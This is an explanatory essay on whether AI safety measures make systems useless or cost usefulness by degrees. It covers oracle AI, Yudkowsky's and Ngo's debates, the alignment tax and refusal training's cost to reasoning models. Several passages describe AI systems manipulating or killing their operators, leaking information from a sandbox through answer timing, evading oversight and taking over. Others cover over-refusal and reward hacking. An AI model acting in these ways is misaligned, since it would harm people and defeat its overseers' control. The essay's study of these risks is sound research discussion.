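# Safe but Useless, or Safe at a Price: Whether AI Safety and Capability Trade Off Sharply or by Degrees

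## Two pictures of the trade-off between safety and usefulness

A developer who wants an AI system to be safe can try to give it aims that match what people want, which researchers call alignment. The developer can also restrict the system so that bad aims and mistakes do less damage. A bounded design does this by limiting what the system can do, plan, output or optimize for. Such limits usually make the system less useful. For example, cutting off an assistant's internet access prevents it from leaking files online but also from looking anything up there. Researchers disagree about how severe this trade-off is, and especially about whether any design is both safe enough to run and useful enough to be worth running.

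The simplest bounded design is an AI that can act in the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls this an Oracle AI. An oracle that knows chemistry can explain a synthesis, but a person has to carry it out. The restriction removes much of what an employer would pay for. The oracle can also still mislead whoever reads its answers, and the paper reports considerable difficulties in controlling even such a narrow system.

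Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is another bounded design. It can stop before a step and wait for approval from its user, who then acts as the overseer, meaning the person, group or model that judges an AI system's actions. Waiting slows the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and that on business plans the users of auto mode, in which the agent works for longer without interruption, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). These are a vendor's figures, and people who turn auto mode on may differ from people who don't, so having fewer prompts may not explain the whole 25%. The 97% is also hard to interpret. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but users who approve that many may have stopped checking them, in which case the prompts take up time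 and add little safety.

Developers can build limits into training as well. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards for its results. Its optimization horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when it learns to choose its present action. A shorter horizon removes the incentive for some long schemes, including some kinds of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not want. But a shorter horizon may also make the agent worse at work that needs planning.

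### The two views

Judging whether a system is "safe enough" and "useful enough" requires setting two levels. The usefulness bar is the least a system must achieve for a stated purpose, and the risk ceiling is the most risk people will accept from it. Designs that clear the bar and stay under the ceiling make up the middle region. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz describes a similar "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, strong enough to deliver a good part of what superintelligence promises but too weak in dangerous areas to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz only conjectures that this zone is useful, but does cite one existing bounded system, the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

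On the sharp-dichotomy view, no design is both safe enough and useful enough unless somebody first solves alignment almost completely. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe but useless*, compares an over-restricted system to scissors with so much padding that they no longer cut paper. The view depends on a demanding purpose, since a simple tool like a spell-checker can be both safe and useful. The purpose here is to prevent a catastrophe from AI in general. LessWrong's *relevant limited AI* lists as an open problem how to describe any AI that is limited enough to be much safer and could still do that. A companion entry reserves the word "relevant" for agents powerful enough to change humanity's overall situation. One way to meet that standard would be a pivotal act, a single large action that ends the danger from other, unaligned AI systems.

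On the graded-cost view, safety measures reduce capability or require money or time by degrees, and a developer can choose how much to give up. One example is CaMeL, a defence for AI agents. It separates the instructions that steer an agent from the data the agent reads, so that a malicious document cannot make the agent send private data out. An agent completes 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL, compared with 84% without a defence. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which cites these figures, treats the seven-point loss as small compared with the benefit of closing off a whole class of attack. Results from one defence on one benchmark are little evidence about systems powerful enough to worry Yudkowsky.

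People who think safety and usefulness trade off by degrees often draw a frontier of designs from which a developer can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* accepts that this trade-off exists at the margin but argues that in practice control adds more usefulness than it removes, because a company will put more agents to work once it can control them. *Keep The Future Human*, which wants the gates to superintelligence closed, still expects "huge utility" from passive oracles and narrow systems. This implies that many designs can be both fairly safe and very useful, which is a stronger claim than the graded view makes, since a trade-off could be gradual and still require giving up too much at every point that matters.

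### The alignment tax

The extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one, in performance, effort or time, is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at the EA Global conference in San Francisco, and reports that he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the sharp dichotomy, although the term is now used to describe graded costs. Christiano was describing the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is merely competent, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He posted the talk and its slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), where Rohin Shah's summary in a comment described the tax as "extra technical cost for safety".

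LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax ("Max Tax"), alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, reality probably falls somewhere between. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes beyond this range, arguing that alignment work may make systems more capable.

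A total tax would make the sharp-dichotomy view true, but a partial tax can be enough. If a purpose requires 60% of full performance, a 50% tax makes the system useless for that purpose.

Yudkowsky himself treats the trade-off as a matter of degree when he discusses development time. The 2017 Alignment Forum page *aligning adds time* compares a project that hurries but stays careful enough for a better than 25% chance of success with one that cuts every corner. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. This is consistent with his claim that the middle region is empty, because that claim is about systems whose safety comes from their limits, while the 50% is a guess at the extra time needed to align a powerful system.

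### One limit, loosened by degrees

A model with a single variable is enough to pull the disagreement apart. Take one limit, and let x stand for how far the developer has loosened it, from x = 0 (as tight as possible) to x = 1 (no limit). For the agent that asks permission, x could be the share of steps it takes without asking. Write u(x) for usefulness and r(x) for risk, the probability of a disaster. The middle region is then every x for which

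u(x) ≥ usefulness bar, and r(x) ≤ risk ceiling.

Let u(x) = x, with a bar of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.1. The numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement. The bar rules out every setting below 0.6, so the rest depends on the risk curve. Suppose r(x) = x². Risk reaches the ceiling at the square root of 0.1, which is about 0.32, little more than halfway to the bar. By the time the system is useful enough, the risk is 0.36. No setting qualifies. Higher powers of x keep risk low for longer and make it climb later:

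| Risk curve r(x) | Risk at the bar (x = 0.6) | Ceiling reached at | Middle region |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.36 | 0.32 | empty |
| x⁵ | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| x⁸ | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| no risk below 0.8, certain disaster above | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The middle region opens once the power passes about 4.5. In the top row, where r(x) = x², both curves are smooth and every gain in safety reduces usefulness, yet the developer finds no point on the line acceptable. In the bottom row, risk jumps at a cliff at 0.8 with no gradation, and the region is the widest of the four. Whether risk rises smoothly, whether the middle region is empty, and whether developers can hit the region and stay in it are therefore separate questions. Much of the debate conflates them, though an argument that settles one can leave the others open.

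The answer also depends on the bar for usefulness and the ceiling on risk. Under r(x) = x², a developer who could accept a risk of 0.36, or make do with a usefulness of 0.31, would have a workable option. Yudkowsky's version of the sharp-dichotomy view doesn't rely on a strict ceiling. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he asks only for "less than certainty of killing literally everyone". With a ceiling of 0.9, the x² curve leaves everything from 0.60 to 0.95 open. To keep the region empty under such a lax ceiling, a defender of the sharp view has to argue that either the bar is very close to 1 or risk rises steeply to near-certainty well before the limit is off.

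A commenter on *relevant limited AI* also sets a high bar, but because of competition. The commenter argues that a safe AI that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one may be useful, but without very good coordination somebody will deploy the cheaper one. A safe system should therefore be nearly as effective as any unsafe system that the same technology allows, so the bar rises whenever competitors improve.

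The line u(x) = x assumes that loosening a limit always adds usefulness. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. An AI cannot tell who is asking for advice, so its advice reaches both a defender, whom it should help, and an attacker, whom it should not. The world is in one of four equally likely states. In two of them, knowing the state lets the defender win outright, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. The defender's expected payoff is one half if the AI says nothing, and also one half if it reveals everything, because the gains and losses cancel. If the AI reveals the state only when that helps the defender, her payoff rises to three quarters, so the best setting lies between silence and full disclosure.

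Their main theorem is bleaker and covers a broad class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the AI always gives the defender enough to work out her best strategy, then an attacker with at least as much computing power can always work out his. An AI that stays silent avoids this harm but gives no help. The theorem proves that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in the extreme case, where the AI must be as helpful as possible in every game. Mattsson and colleagues say it is less clear how to quantify the trade-off, for instance whether an AI could be completely harmless if it were slightly less helpful. Whether there is a middle region depends on how large that trade-off is.

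A real system also has many limits, which a single x cannot represent. Mateusz pictures a space with one dimension for each capability, where a developer can loosen the limit on one capability and keep the limit on another tight. The post's laboratory assistant needs to search the literature and design experiments, but does not need to be good at persuading people. Two equally useful designs can carry very different risks, so a region that looks empty along one line through this space may not be empty along another. Separating capabilities this way is harder in some fields. Mateusz calls a field high-risk when the abilities that bring the benefits are hard to separate from those that do the damage, and includes medical research and safety-critical software in this group.

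Even if a middle region exists, the developer still has to land in it. If she can set x only to within 0.05 either way, the region must be at least 0.1 wide. The x⁵ curve's region is too narrow. If she aims at its middle, 0.615, the true setting may be as low as 0.565, which is too weak, or as high as 0.665, where the risk is 0.13. On the x⁸ curve any target from 0.65 to 0.70 will do, and with the cliff any target from 0.65 to 0.75. She has more room to aim with the cliff, but a larger error is far worse. A slip to 0.81 makes disaster certain, whereas a slip equally far past the edge of the x⁸ region, to 0.76, raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.11.

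Settings also change over time. Mateusz points out that the same model can gain abilities when somebody builds it into an agent scaffold, the software that lets a model act on its own outputs and use tools. Users loosen limits too. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which newcomers to Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy.

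## The argument that safe designs are useless and useful designs unsafe

Yudkowsky describes "safe but useless" as a critic's accusation that a particular safety measure makes an AI safe only if developers apply it so strictly that the AI can no longer do anything worthwhile. In his analogy, padded scissors might still cut clay, but he doesn't accept that as a defence unless somebody can name something very useful to do by cutting clay. So a defender of a limited AI has to show that it can do something people need, and the need Yudkowsky has in mind is saving the world.

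### An oracle that can only report proofs

Suppose a developer has a superintelligent AI that she doesn't trust. She wants to learn something from it without giving it a chance to manipulate her, so she lets it tell her only whether a mathematical statement is provable. The scheme has five steps.

1. She chooses a statement and gives it to the AI, which runs in a shielded box.
2. The AI looks for a formal proof from accepted axioms, such as those of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics.
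3. It hands the proof to a verifier, a simple program in a sandbox. The AI doesn't know the verifier's exact code, which makes the verifier harder to attack.
4. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then throws the proof away.
5. The developer sees the 1 or the 0 and nothing else.

She can trust a 1 even though she can't trust the AI. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but checking it is mechanical, and an invalid proof gets a 0 however clever the AI is. She learns much less from a 0, because the AI may have found a proof and withheld it. The AI can influence which true theorems she hears about, but it can't make her believe a false one. And because the proof never leaves the sandbox, the AI can't use its text to persuade anyone to release it. The timing of the answer could carry a little extra information (about ten more bits if it may arrive in any of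 1,000 seconds), so a careful developer would fix the reporting time as well.

Mathematicians would presumably welcome a provability oracle, but Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows how to save the world by sometimes learning for certain that a theorem is provable. Declaring that everyone should build only provability oracles wouldn't help either. According to LessWrong's page on limited AI, humanity can't coordinate well enough to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely, and the oracle gives its owner no obvious way to stop other people from building a different kind. For anyone who wants to study the problem mathematically, Yudkowsky recommends a rock as the ideal model of an agent with maximum safety and minimum usefulness.

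### From an open problem to a denial

The same LessWrong page includes a request for a better example and lists three ways a limited AI might qualify. It might do a task whose goal is exceptionally easy to specify, leaving less room to satisfy the letter of the goal in a harmful way. It might run on a known algorithm that doesn't improve itself. Or developers might narrow its options so drastically that they can foresee all of them, while still including a trustworthy solution that nobody could have found otherwise. The provability oracle nearly fits the third description, but its solutions don't solve the problem that matters. The page leaves the question open, since its "Additional difficulties" section contains only a placeholder for an explanation of what goes wrong when somebody says "We just need AI that does X!"

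By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer treated the question as open. In *AGI Ruin* he considers what he calls a pivotal weak act, which an AI could perform while still "passively safe", meaning too weak to be a threat whatever its goals. The act would have to be something people can't simply do today, and it would have to stop anyone else from destroying the world a year later with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He says that nobody has named such an act because none exists. People can't solve the problem now, he argues, because opponents of roughly equal ability don't want it solved. An AI that solves it must therefore work out things that people were not close to working out, and an AI that can do that is no longer weak.

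His usual example of a strong enough act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power the real task would need, not as a recommendation.

Yudkowsky also points out that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none, which is some evidence that none exist. But he also says that every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable, and that he uses the GPU example partly to avoid naming the act he has in mind. If the people who think about such acts don't describe them in public, the lack of public examples is weaker evidence for an outsider than it would be in an ordinary field of research.

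### The argument as four premises

*AGI Ruin* is, by its author's own account, a poorly organized list, and Yudkowsky doesn't lay out a single proof in it. But the parts that concern limited AI fit together like this:

1. To be useful enough, an AI has to do something that changes the world's situation, by preventing others from building an AI that destroys it.
2. Doing that takes strong and general planning, the ability to search many possible courses of action, in unfamiliar fields, for one that leads to a chosen outcome.
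3. Strong planning is dangerous unless developers have solved alignment almost completely.
4. A limit tight enough to remove the danger also removes the planning.

If all four premises are true, the sharp-dichotomy view follows. The first is about the world, specifically how many groups will be able to build dangerous AI, how quickly they will follow one another, and what governments will do about it. The third and fourth are about minds and which kinds our training methods tend to produce. The second is partly about the world and partly about minds, since how much planning a task takes depends on who is trying to prevent it.

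The words "almost completely" in premise 3 can mislead, because alignment needn't be perfect. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks that a developer who got the risk of extinction below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. In his view, then, the risk stays close to 1 through nearly all of the alignment work and then drops steeply. The argument depends heavily on this steep drop, because if risk fell steadily as alignment improved, a half-aligned AI with some limits on it might be acceptable. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that alignment will break when an AI becomes much more capable, but he has no measurements of how risk changes as alignment improves, and it's hard to see how anybody could have had them in 2022.

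His premises are predictions about what developers will manage with methods like today's, at the first attempt, before a competitor does. He doesn't claim that any of this is impossible in principle. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

### Agents that need an overseer's approval

A natural way to avoid premise 4 is to let the AI plan as well as it can but require an overseer's approval before it acts.

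In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky answers with a dilemma. If the overseer can work out all the effects of a plan before approving it, the AI is much weaker than people in that field, and too weak for a pivotal act. Otherwise, the overseer's approval doesn't show that the plan is safe. He compares the overseer to someone in the thirteenth century who is shown a correct design for an air conditioner. They couldn't tell that cold air would come out, because the machine relies on physical laws they have never heard of.

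Yudkowsky's own provability oracle shows that the dilemma can't hold for everything. Checking can be far easier than finding, so a simple program can reliably check a superintelligence's work that it could never have done itself. Yudkowsky's argument requires plans to differ from proofs, and they do differ in an important way, because people wrote the rules that decide whether a proof is valid but only partly understand the world in which a plan takes effect. Plenty of work lies between the two, though. For example, an engineer can load-test a bridge that she couldn't have designed. Yudkowsky's general argument makes it look unlikely that any plan that would prevent a catastrophe can be checked well enough, but settling the question requires looking at particular plans.

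Christiano proposed a way for the overseer to keep up with the agent it oversees. Many copies of a weak, well-behaved agent work together, which makes the group more capable than any one of them. Developers then train a new agent to imitate the group, put copies of the new agent together, and repeat. Each new agent is only slightly more capable than the last and has a smarter group to oversee it.

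Yudkowsky wrote up his objections in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. One objection concerns copies that each work for a single day and get no further than learning algebra. Yudkowsky asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If none of the copies ever understands the method, he argued, they are only carrying out the steps of a larger program, and their good intentions have no influence over what that program does. He saw a similar problem with having an AI imitate people. An AI that could do so almost perfectly would already be dangerously powerful, and a weaker one might imitate them too loosely to inherit their good behaviour. He concluded that the scheme fails if the AIs are weak and kills everyone if they are superintelligent. *Safe but useless* makes the same accusation, using the padding on scissors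 as its example where Yudkowsky uses the quality of the imitation.

Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties, but not that the group's safety depends on its members' good intentions adding up. He thought AIs become dangerous when something in the system optimizes for the wrong thing, and he hoped to combine the agents without introducing such optimization. A poor imitation would then make many mistakes but wouldn't turn against anyone. He thought that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether hard thinking can be broken into small pieces, and he suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. That seems the right way to treat premise 4, which sounds like a law when Yudkowsky states it in general terms but becomes an open empirical question once someone specifies a particular limit.

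### Ngo's case for intermediate systems

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a broader case for the middle ground. He and Yudkowsky argued about it online in September 2021, and Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published the conversation.

Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looks very hard, but he was more hopeful because he expected less capable AIs to do much of the work first. He thought people could plausibly build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do while being much less agentic. By this he roughly meant that they would lack large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Such an AI might make a breakthrough in alignment research before any AI was good enough at seeking power that it could take over.

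He reasoned that evolution selected people for surviving and getting ahead in their tribes, and did very little to make them good at science. Each child also has to relearn what its parents knew, which favours minds that can learn and pursue almost anything. A neural network that developers train to answer questions or prove theorems is under much less pressure of this kind. GPT-3, the language model that both men kept returning to, could do some reasoning without being very agentic. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, Ngo started from the observation that AI had met several of its grand challenges with systems far less general than people had expected.

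He also described a possible example of such a system, an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason extremely well over that span but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training never rewarded long-term memory.

Yudkowsky replied by analogy that a system that drives red cars well will also be able to drive blue ones, even if it has never done so, because the skill is the same. He thought that proving theorems, doing research and outwitting people have much more in common than Ngo supposed, and that people who don't know what these tasks share will overestimate how easily a system could do one without the others. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend toward the opposite mistake of lumping them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would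 be much more likely to assume that any thinking creature can both see and hear.

At that point the argument depends on what the tasks share, and Yudkowsky said several times that he didn't know how to convey his account of it. He thought that would take exercises he hadn't yet devised. He may well be right about the shared structure, but a reader of the transcript can't check it and has to rely on examples, which support both sides. The breadth of GPT-3's generalization favours Yudkowsky. By his account, it exceeded even what he had predicted years earlier when arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AIs to need separate training for each field. But GPT-3 could also do some reasoning without being very agentic, which favours Ngo.

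Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed less about particular limits. Yudkowsky thought that restricting a model's attention window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, was a sensible way to make a pivotal act less dangerous, though he didn't think all such tactics together would make it safe. He recalled that TransformerXL, a model trained on a window of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), was later found to work with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase would have surprised him a little, but it wouldn't have surprised Yudkowsky.

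Ngo then proposed an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and doesn't try to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. Someone would only need to describe the real world to it as the hypothetical and carry out its plan to turn it into the planner that everyone feared. He thought the danger came from finding a path through the real world to some difficult outcome, and that it mattered little who or what took the final steps.

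Ngo asked whether training could at least get the AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI which designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the fraction would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought. This is the most demanding version of premise 3. It is plausible for an AI that could kill everybody with one completed bad idea, but much less plausible for an AI whose bad ideas people could catch or survive. Ngo was mostly talking about the latter kind.

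Yudkowsky's own answers also describe a scale of danger with many steps. He thought that an AGI of "village idiot" level, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, provided Ngo was right about its inner workings. He worried more about one at Einstein's level. A superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't agentic seemed possible to him, and plausibly much easier to build than other powerful systems. He said science is more dangerous than proving theorems because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and perhaps plan experiments. An AI that only analysed data it had no part in producing, such as data from a particle collider it didn't build or run, would fall between the two. He put designing nanosystems near the dangerous end of the scale, and Ngo's favourite task, solving alignment, even further along. He thought solving alignment would require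 an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

Whenever Ngo proposed something from the safer end of this scale, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with it. He offered to build "a very safe rock" for anybody who could save the world using a rock. He also described a case in which a limited AI would be enough. If aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, then building a shallow theorem-prover would be a plausible way to save the world. Premise 2 fails in this case because saving the world no longer takes strong and general planning. Premise 4 still holds because the theorem-prover lacks that kind of planning. No such aliens exist, and nobody has thought of a substitute. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 1, which sets the task, and on how much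 planning that task takes.

### One decisive act or many small improvements

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with a forecast about competitors. In a chat with mostly anonymous invitees, also in September 2021, he imagined that the AI company DeepMind would build AGI first and somebody else would have it within another year. Two years later it would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, home hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. The first few groups might have the sense not to run their systems at full power, but sooner or later one group would. He remarks in *AGI Ruin* that if all anyone needed was an object that doesn't do dangerous things, they could use a sponge. A limit that a developer puts on its own AI does nothing to stop another group from running a system at full power.

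An invitee asked Yudkowsky whether his gloom came mainly from technical or social difficulties. Yudkowsky said technical, because no handful of cooperating projects could stop the next group from building AGI. The invitee objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination failure. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a humanity with a telepathic hivemind, and that the problem is technical relative to any remotely plausible amount of coordination. So he calls it technical because he holds the politics fixed. Someone who expects more from treaties, or from governments that track AI chips, could agree with everything he says about minds and still set the usefulness bar much lower.

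Ngo suggested two political pivotal acts of his own. One was to monitor every potential AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would scare key decision-makers into holding AI back. AI might help with both, and neither obviously requires an AI that designs nanomachines. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky wouldn't think them pivotal enough and chose not to argue about geopolitics. He had already said that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default".

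The philosopher Joe Carlsmith turned this unease into a direct reply in 2025. The world's safety, he argues, can come from a very large number of separate improvements by many different people and AI systems, none of them dramatic. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", and credits the underlying point to Christiano, who wrote in 2022 that no particular act has to be pivotal in order to greatly reduce the risk. Carlsmith's candidates include AIs that help to

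- find and fix weaknesses in the world's software, so that a rogue AI has fewer computers to break into;
- watch for signs that a rogue AI is already at work;
- improve tests and forecasts of what a new system might do, so that developers know when to stop;
- design ways for rival companies or countries to check that the others are keeping an agreement.

If he is right, an AI can be useful by making a good contribution, without being powerful enough to carry out a pivotal act on its own. Premise 2 is then much weaker too, because most of these jobs don't involve outplanning the whole world.

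Yudkowsky would probably answer as he does in *AGI Ruin*, where he says that letting GPT-4 improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't prevent Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later. That is surely true of the Twitter bot, but it doesn't follow that a thousand such improvements would fail together. Whether they would depends on how well they reach the most reckless developer.

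To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that ten developers will each build a powerful AI, and that each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 65%. If better tests and alignment methods cut every developer's risk to 1%, the total falls to about 10%, with no decisive act by anyone. Now suppose that nine developers adopt the improvements but the tenth ignores them and runs a 90% risk. In this second case, which is the one Yudkowsky expects, the total is about 91%, and further care by the other nine hardly changes it.

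But some of Carlsmith's improvements don't need the tenth developer's cooperation. Secure software and early detection protect people from a dangerous AI whoever built it. If they stopped nine out of ten would-be catastrophes, the total in the second case would fall from 91% back to about 10%. Yudkowsky would deny that they could do this. He thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could order DNA by email, persuade or bribe somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and kill everyone with the nanomachines that follow. Secure software is not much help against such an AI. So the dispute about premise 1 depends partly on how capable the worst AI will be by the time the defences are in place, which means the claims about the world can't be fully separated from the claims about minds. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that any AI capable enough to make these improvements could also take over.

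Even the provability oracle looks a little less useless given Carlsmith's view that AI could radically improve the world's cybersecurity if it could formally verify enough code. The statement that a program meets its security specification is a mathematical claim, and in many cases a provable one. A developer could submit such statements to the oracle and trust every 1 it returned. People would still have to write the programs and the specifications, and a wrong specification would make the answer worthless. The oracle would not stop anyone from building AGI, but it could help protect some computers that a rogue AI might otherwise break into.

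## The alignment tax and what safety training has cost so far

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued in 2021 about AIs that nobody had built, so they had little to measure. People who think safety and capability trade off by degrees now have more evidence to work with. Developers routinely train language models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers can test the same model before and after that training to see what it lost. In published experiments, the losses range from none to about two thirds of a model's accuracy, and some models improve. It's less clear how far these results bear on Yudkowsky's argument, because teaching a model not to explain bomb-making is very different from stopping it from outwitting its overseer.

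### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI, separated three kinds of alignment tax in December 2022 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with strict safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike adds that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not explain the difference in adoption.

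A development tax consists of researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who write and rate example answers. OpenAI paid this tax to make InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that the tax came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of the work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the cost doesn't automatically grow with the model.

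A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a pretrained model and having an aligned one to release. For GPT-3, OpenAI's wait was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a pretty good aligned model in three months because it could reuse much of the code and data. Pausing training or holding back a release for safety also adds to this tax.

Leike also suggests a way to put a performance tax into money. If an aligned model needs T% more computing when it runs to get back to the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. Suppose the developer recovers the old score by having the model answer every question twice and keeping the better answer. That doubles the computing, so the tax is 100%. If instead one task in ten needs four answers and the rest need one, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing, a tax of 30%. (Leike puts it at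 40%, because he counts all four answers and not just the three extra ones.)

The conversion works only when repeated attempts help. A model that has learned to refuse a legitimate medical question will probably refuse it four times out of four, and no amount of extra computing will recover the answer.

### Paying the tax and reducing it

Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, which markovial and Dakara, who wrote LessWrong's entry on the subject, describe as companies and governments being willing to bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, people might also persuade developers individually or help groups of them coordinate. The other response is to reduce the tax, either by speeding up work on kinds of AI that people already know how to align or by finding ways to align the kinds developers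 are building anyway.

Accepting the alignment tax means trading usefulness for safety along the existing frontier, while reducing the tax shifts the frontier, so that a developer gives up less usefulness for the same safety. Suppose a training method can produce a model with safety 80 and usefulness 75, or one with safety 90 and usefulness 50, using invented scores out of 100. If a developer needs safety of at least 90 and usefulness of at least 60, neither model is acceptable, and being willing to give up more usefulness doesn't help. A better method that produces a model with safety 90 and usefulness 80 would meet both requirements.

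How large an alignment tax a developer can accept also depends on what the AI is for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be too much for a product with close competitors, but that a far larger one could be acceptable for an AI doing alignment research. Suppose the alignment work for each new generation of AI takes computing worth 1% of that generation's development cost. A tax of 1,000% would raise that share to only 11%. This no longer holds if the tax grows from one generation to the next, because the increases compound.

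### The usual formula and the early results

Most researchers measure only the performance tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after),

where Φ is the model's score on a chosen set of general tests, first before safety training and then after it. A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a gain.

The measured tax depends on the choice of tests and starting model. A model that has started refusing harmless questions about medicine will show no tax on a set of mathematics problems. Sun, Zhang and colleagues define the tax relative to a pretrained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" models, which already follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Their figures therefore measure the tax from further safety training, beyond what the models' makers had already done.

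In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax. The best-known early measurement came from InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), which got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation as OpenAI trained it. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the new training reversed most of the decline. Bai and colleagues (2022) found that larger models gained from alignment training.

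Alignment training can make a model more useful, because a pretrained model is trained to predict text, not to help users, and so is hard to use. Leike reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. He thought the alignment tax on usability was strongly negative for most customers, meaning that the training made the model much easier for them to use.

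But alignment training in this sense teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Learning to follow instructions makes it more useful almost by definition. Training it to refuse seems more likely to make it less useful, and Leike points out that the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out content restrictions. Most of the later measurements concern refusal.

### What refusal cost reasoning models

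Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science but doesn't reliably make them safer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, conclude that the best reasoning models often have safety weaknesses as bad as or worse than those of ordinary models.

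Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried to repair one such model, s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by giving Qwen-32B-instruct extra training in reasoning. They trained it separately on two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through each set five times. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every refusal follows the same short thought, while in SafeChain the model first reasons at length about the request.

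They then measured accuracy on AIME24 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (also mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had a separate moderation model count the harmful answers.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
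| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

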